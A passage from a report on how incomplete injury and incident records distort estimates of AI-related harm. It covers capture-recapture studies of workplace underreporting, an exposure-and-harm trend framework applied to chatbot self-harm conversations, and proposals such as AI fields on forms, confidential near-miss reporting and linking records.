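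Volvo, in its simulations, and Anthropic, in its replays, changed one factor and checked whether the outcome changed. The forklift investigators reported no such test, but their account still identifies the restart as a step that someone could change. The entry "restarted automatically while a worker was under the forks" would be more useful to another warehouse than "robot" or "worker error".

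## How much goes unreported and how that distorts the picture

Investigators examine only a few accidents, so anyone estimating how often AI systems fail has to rely on incident counts, which are incomplete. Researchers have measured the undercount of workplace injuries in general, but the studies below did not examine injuries involving AI separately.

### Matching two incomplete lists

Nobody has a full list of American workplace injuries. Two partial lists come from employers' answers to the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey and from claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. If being on one list doesn't make an injury more or less likely to be on the other, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many injuries each list misses. This method is called capture–recapture, and biologists first used it to count wild animals.

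estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both

*Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) applied this method to six states for 1998 to 2001, using only injuries that kept people off work long enough to qualify for benefits. The figures for Washington State, scaled up from samples, were 200,254 injuries on the compensation list, 110,312 on the survey list and 104,664 on both. The survey therefore contained 52 percent of the compensation cases. If it also contained 52 percent of the injuries missing from the compensation list, the true total was about 211,000, and about 5,000 injuries were on neither list.

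The table gives their estimates after adjusting for differences such as age, industry and type of injury.

| State | In the survey | In compensation claims | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 55% | 93% | 96% |
| West Virginia | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| Oregon | 56% | 77% | 88% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 75% | 92% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 67% | 84% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 65% | 87% |

Across the six states, the survey missed almost 340,000 of roughly 850,000 injuries, or 40 percent. The survey has the same rules everywhere, so the differences between states were surprising. Because of those differences, a single national correction would not work.

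The two lists probably aren't independent. The same person may fill in both forms, and an injury that a worker never reports to a supervisor will rarely appear on either. This makes the real undercount larger than the table suggests. When Boden and Ozonoff assumed that being on one list multiplied an injury's odds of being on the other by five, the number missing from the survey rose to more than 610,000.

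Matching errors can make the undercount look larger than it is, because an injury looks unreported if researchers fail to recognise it on the second list. *Establishment Characteristics in Injury Underreporting* (Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto, 2016) linked nine years of Washington records, using unemployment insurance data to match them more accurately. It found about 70 percent of eligible compensation claims in the survey, compared with 52 percent in the earlier study. It also covered government workers, whose injuries were the most likely to be in the survey, so better matching explains at most part of the gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* gives a range of 20 to 70 percent for the undercount in studies of this type, and mentions other work that found a smaller one. A reasonable reading of the better-documented estimates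 is that between a quarter and a half of lost-time injuries go uncounted.

Some injuries are more likely to go unreported than others. Wuellner and colleagues found that small workplaces generally reported less than large ones. *Using Capture‐Recapture Analysis to Identify Factors Associated with Differential Reporting* (Pierce, Nestoriak and Boden) found that in Wisconsin the survey was better at picking up relatively acute injuries. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) matched a national register with insurance records and found more under-reporting among people in insecure jobs. All three patterns make the statistics more likely to miss a temporary picker at a small warehouse whose scanner gives her a sore wrist.

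### What audits and workers' own accounts add

Employers must report severe injuries directly to OSHA, but the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) states that they failed to report at least half of them. The auditors took this figure from OSHA's former head, who had written "perhaps 50 percent or more" and relied partly on comparisons with state compensation claims.

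The audit also cites a firmer number from Massachusetts, where employers had reported only 38 of the 120 most serious amputations (32 percent). Employers had limited reason to worry about reporting late, since OSHA had not issued the fines it should have for 17 of the 21 late reports the auditors sampled.

Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports. If employers reported half of such accidents, the true total would be about 154. At the Massachusetts reporting rate, it would be about 240. Both figures are only illustrations, because factories with robots are often large, and large employers may report more reliably.

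Many workplaces have also failed in the simpler duty of sending in their yearly injury totals. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared OSHA and Census data and estimated that 35 percent of the workplaces required to send totals did so for 2016, and 42 percent for 2017. These were the early years of electronic filing, so compliance may have improved since.

Employers can't record injuries and illnesses they don't know about. In *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 American studies in which 20 to 91 percent of workers had not reported an injury or illness to management or a compensation programme. The range is wide because the studies asked about different things. In one, 91 percent of nursing home workers with low back pain had filed no compensation claim. In another, 20 percent of apprentice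 carpenters had kept an injury from their managers at some point. Several others concerned needlestick injuries in health care. Workers said they hadn't reported because they were afraid, because reporting took time, or because they thought the injury was minor or part of the job.

Severe injuries are much more likely to be compensated. In an Australian survey cited in *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia*, 35.9 percent of injured workers had received compensation in 2010, compared with 80 percent of those who lost more than a week of work.

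There is less evidence from outside the workplace. A European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent and a government agency 10 percent. For medical devices, the study that Kenner described found that late or incomplete reports left at least 12,000 events out of the count. But coverage can be high. Another study estimated that US aviation's reporting systems received reports of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

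All these studies treat an injury as reported once it is in the record, even if the entry says only "fell on floor". A count of AI incidents will miss AI-related injuries recorded that way, as well as those never recorded. If a survey picks up 60 percent of the injuries that robots' software causes, and one in ten of those entries has enough detail for a reader to suspect the software, the count will include six of every hundred such injuries.

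### Why records can triple while harm stays the same

Missing records would matter less if the missing share never changed. The relationship is simple:

recorded events = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share recorded

The last term is the share of harms that pass through all six filters between an event and a public record. Suppose an AI product's use doubles in a year, while it becomes half as dangerous per use and gets much more press attention.

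| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Actual harms | 100 | 100 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 15% |
| Records | 5 | 15 |
| Records per million uses | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The number of records triples, although the product harms as many people as before. Dividing by exposure, the usual remedy, doesn't fix this. Because use has doubled, records per million uses rise by half even though the true rate of harm falls by half.

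A product could also look safer while causing more harm, if journalists lost interest in it and a smaller share of its harms was recorded. If use stayed at 10 million, the harm rate doubled from 10 to 20 per million and the share recorded fell from 15 to 5 percent, actual harms would rise from 100 to 200 while records fell from 15 to 10.

Changes in reporting rules can quickly shift the share of accidents that gets recorded. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, note that NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes of automated and assisted vehicles in the two years after it made reporting compulsory. The first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it would be wrong to read them as a twelvefold rise in danger.

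### A framework that estimates use and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way around the problem, borrowed from epidemiology. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, followed by a combination of partial sources, then expert judgment. If plausible values span more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

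The two trends together put the question into one of four categories, or leave it unclassified if the evidence is too weak.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

The product in the worked example would be "mitigating", though its record count looks like an emergency.

In a case study of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, the available sources give very different impressions of what happened between 2024 and 2025.

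| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after clean-up | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
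| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

Of the 12 AIID entries for 2025, six described individuals, three described safety tests and three described wider patterns. Two of the entries on wider patterns account for nearly all the harms in the second row. One of these two was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so one company announcement helped raise the total by several orders of magnitude. Even the upper figure of 110,025 is less than 3 percent of the estimated 4 million.

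The larger estimates come from multiplying three numbers. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They based the share of bad responses on OpenAI's tests of successive models, using 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.

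The yearly totals show only a rise, but weekly estimates from the same data climbed until July 2025 and then dropped sharply when the safer model arrived. The estimate was about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and a reversal within one period.

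The estimate also relies heavily on data from OpenAI. The company's tests used "challenging" conversations, so applying the results to every conversation on the subject probably makes the total too high. The estimated fall in harm per conversation depends entirely on those tests and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, they put the probability of "mitigating" at 59 percent, "unclassifiable" at 32 percent and "escalating" at 10 percent.

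The paper defends the approach on the grounds that a constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. That is correct, but the recorded share of AI harms is unlikely to stay constant while laws and press interest are changing. To deal with this, the case study takes its trend from usage data and treats the database figures only as a minimum. The framework could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams because no usage data existed, but that result is more useful than a chart of rising incident counts.

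### Which failures each record makes look common

The share of injuries recorded at any one time also differs by type of harm. Suppose robots cause 100 crushing injuries and 1,000 strains in a year. If employers log 60 percent of the crushing injuries and 15 percent of the strains, their records will contain 60 crushing injuries and 150 strains. Crushing injuries will then make up 29 percent of recorded cases, when they are actually 9 percent of all cases. If newspapers cover ten of the crushing injuries and none of the strains, a database built from news reports will contain only crushing injuries.

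The table lists the main distortions in each kind of record. Some are inferred from studies of underreporting, and others from the rules for which incidents are included.

| Record | Overstates | Understates |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace logs and surveys | Sudden injuries at large employers | Slow strain, small firms, insecure workers, any part played by software |
| Hospital samples | Harm from familiar products that patients can name | Rare faults, and harm that needs no emergency visit |
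| Recalls | Faults that a company can identify and correct | Harm from products that work as designed, and faults fixed by a quiet update |
| Medical device reports | Visible breakdowns, and a few heavily reported products | Wrong results that nobody traced to the device |
| Crash reports | Minor crashes caused by other drivers, and makers whose cars send back data | Near misses, and makers that learn of few crashes |
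| News-based databases | Sudden, dramatic events in English, and AI as the cause | Gradual or widespread harm, and ordinary industrial accidents |
| Reports under AI laws | Deaths and large disruptions | Small harms to many people, and near misses |
| Investigations | Severe or novel accidents | Routine ones |

Software causes account for 46 percent of recalls of AI medical devices, but processing errors inside the device made up only 11 percent of the adverse event reports that researchers sorted by hand. Most of the other reports were of scans that failed for mechanical reasons. Both figures can be right because they count different things. A software flaw in every unit produces one recall, while a scanner arm that keeps sticking produces a report each time. Neither figure measures what share of harmed patients were harmed by software, though most readers would assume it does.

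Road vehicles show a similar split between crash reports and the cases that led to an investigation or recall. In the typical crash report, someone runs into an automated car that is standing still. In the Tempe investigation and Waymo's first recall, the software failed to predict how something on the road would move. A regulator deciding what to test would learn more from the investigation and the recall, but estimating an insurance premium would require the crash reports.

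The two groups of sources differ most on misuse. In the pooled news databases, malicious misuse outnumbers system failures by more than three to one. Injury codes, recalls and device reports contain almost no deliberate misuse, because people don't use those systems to report harms such as deepfakes. A ranking of AI's dangers based on either group alone would mostly reflect how the data was collected.

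### Adding an AI field to existing forms

The easiest fix is to add questions to forms that people already fill in. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend reporting AI events through existing systems where possible, with cross-references to alert other agencies. The report of a failed medical device would still go to the FDA, but other regulators could find it.

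As with hospitals, the questions should cover only facts. A supervisor could record the machine's maker, model and software version, and whether it was moving under its own power. The Ohio picker's employer could get all of that from a label and a call to the vendor. Someone with technical knowledge could later work out which models used AI.

Three extra questions that apply only when a powered machine was involved would be a small burden, although longer forms may discourage reporting, and workers in the review by Kyung and colleagues complained about the effort. A more serious objection is that companies exploit definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that when some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach reporting rules, companies also failed to report breaches in which the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states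 that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent. A manufacturer that prefers to call its software "automation" could avoid ticking a box marked "AI involved" in the same way. Asking for a model name and version number would leave much less room for argument.

Privacy rules could undo some of the benefit. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standardised reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough that each holds a good number of cases. In workplace injury reports, free text is the only place where software is now occasionally mentioned, so removing it would lose that information. The paper's solution is to vary the detail by recipient, which would let researchers read the full text under confidentiality rules, as Layne did with the fatal census.

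Adding a field for AI involvement to injury records would create a break in the data series. Recorded AI injuries would jump from almost nothing in the field's first year, and readers could mistake that for a real increase. The field would still miss injuries that employers never log.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In a hospital study cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm and under 1 percent caused major harm. Near misses could therefore reveal an AI fault long before it kills anyone, but the AI reporting laws hardly cover them.

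The usual model for voluntary incident reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which American pilots and other aviation staff have sent in more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposes a similar voluntary hub for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, like NASA, has no power to punish companies.

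A confidential reporting system modelled on aviation's may not work as well in another industry. NASA also runs one for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it ineffective. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries and concluded that it is unclear whether the aviation model suits AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no trade unions, whereas unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

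ASRS can protect a pilot from losing a licence. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, so immunity from a regulator would matter much less to them. Robusto's proposal partly addresses this by adding protection against employer retaliation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering companies liability protection or regulatory credit for disclosing near misses.

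Voluntary systems also miss a great deal. Dixon and Frase report that over about six years, New York's compulsory system for hospital errors recorded 11,028 adverse events, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state. The two systems used different definitions, but a gap of more than 60 to 1 is too large to ignore. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns of the opposite problem, that spurious reports could swamp an open channel.

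Neither problem prevents the discovery of new kinds of failure, because a single good report can reveal one. But they do mean that the number of near-miss reports can't be used to estimate how common near misses are. The duty to report serious harm would have to stay in place alongside the confidential channel. European aviation law already combines the two, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites it as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with not punishing the person who reports. Wei and Heim add that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible for them, because the two aims often call for opposite designs. Pursuing both could therefore require separate channels.

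### Linking records and adding exposure

The third repair is to connect existing records and add usage figures. In the six states that Boden and Ozonoff studied, the survey alone captured 51 to 76 percent of injuries, while the survey and compensation claims together captured 84 to 97 percent. Aviation's high coverage of wildlife collisions also comes from several sources. Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff added detail to 7 percent of the cases that someone else had already reported.

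Linked records can show which companies underreport. If insurance claims reveal many crashes that a carmaker never reported, the regulator can tell a safe fleet from one that sends back little data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests checking companies' reports against independent databases for the same purpose.

The counts could be turned into rates with exposure data, ideally for each version of the software, such as miles driven, scans read, hours worked near robots and conversations held. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, for example, uses the medical records of large groups of patients, so its analysts know how many people received a vaccine as well as how many fell ill. Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence that continuous analysis of such data detects problems faster. The same approach could detect the mammogram program's rising miss rate.

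A regulator could collect usage figures in confidence and publish only the rates, since companies will object that the figures are commercially sensitive. Privacy is a harder problem, because matching two lists usually requires names and dates of birth. Boden and Ozonoff matched lists under strict confidentiality rules, which shows that researchers can do this, but not that agencies could do it routinely. OSHA officials told the auditors that compensation data weren't readily available in every state. Of nine states that answered a survey, only three used such data to look for unreported injuries.

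Linking two records of the same accident by date and victim would improve the count of injuries, but it would not show how many involved AI if neither record identified the software. Reports would first need fields for the model and version.

Linking records can't reveal a harm that was never recorded. Mengesha and colleagues say that conversations about self-harm are too private for most people to report, and they recommend using surveys and data from the chatbot companies. A yearly survey asking a random sample of users whether a chatbot had encouraged them to hurt themselves would have its own errors, but press attention would affect it much less than it affects the databases.
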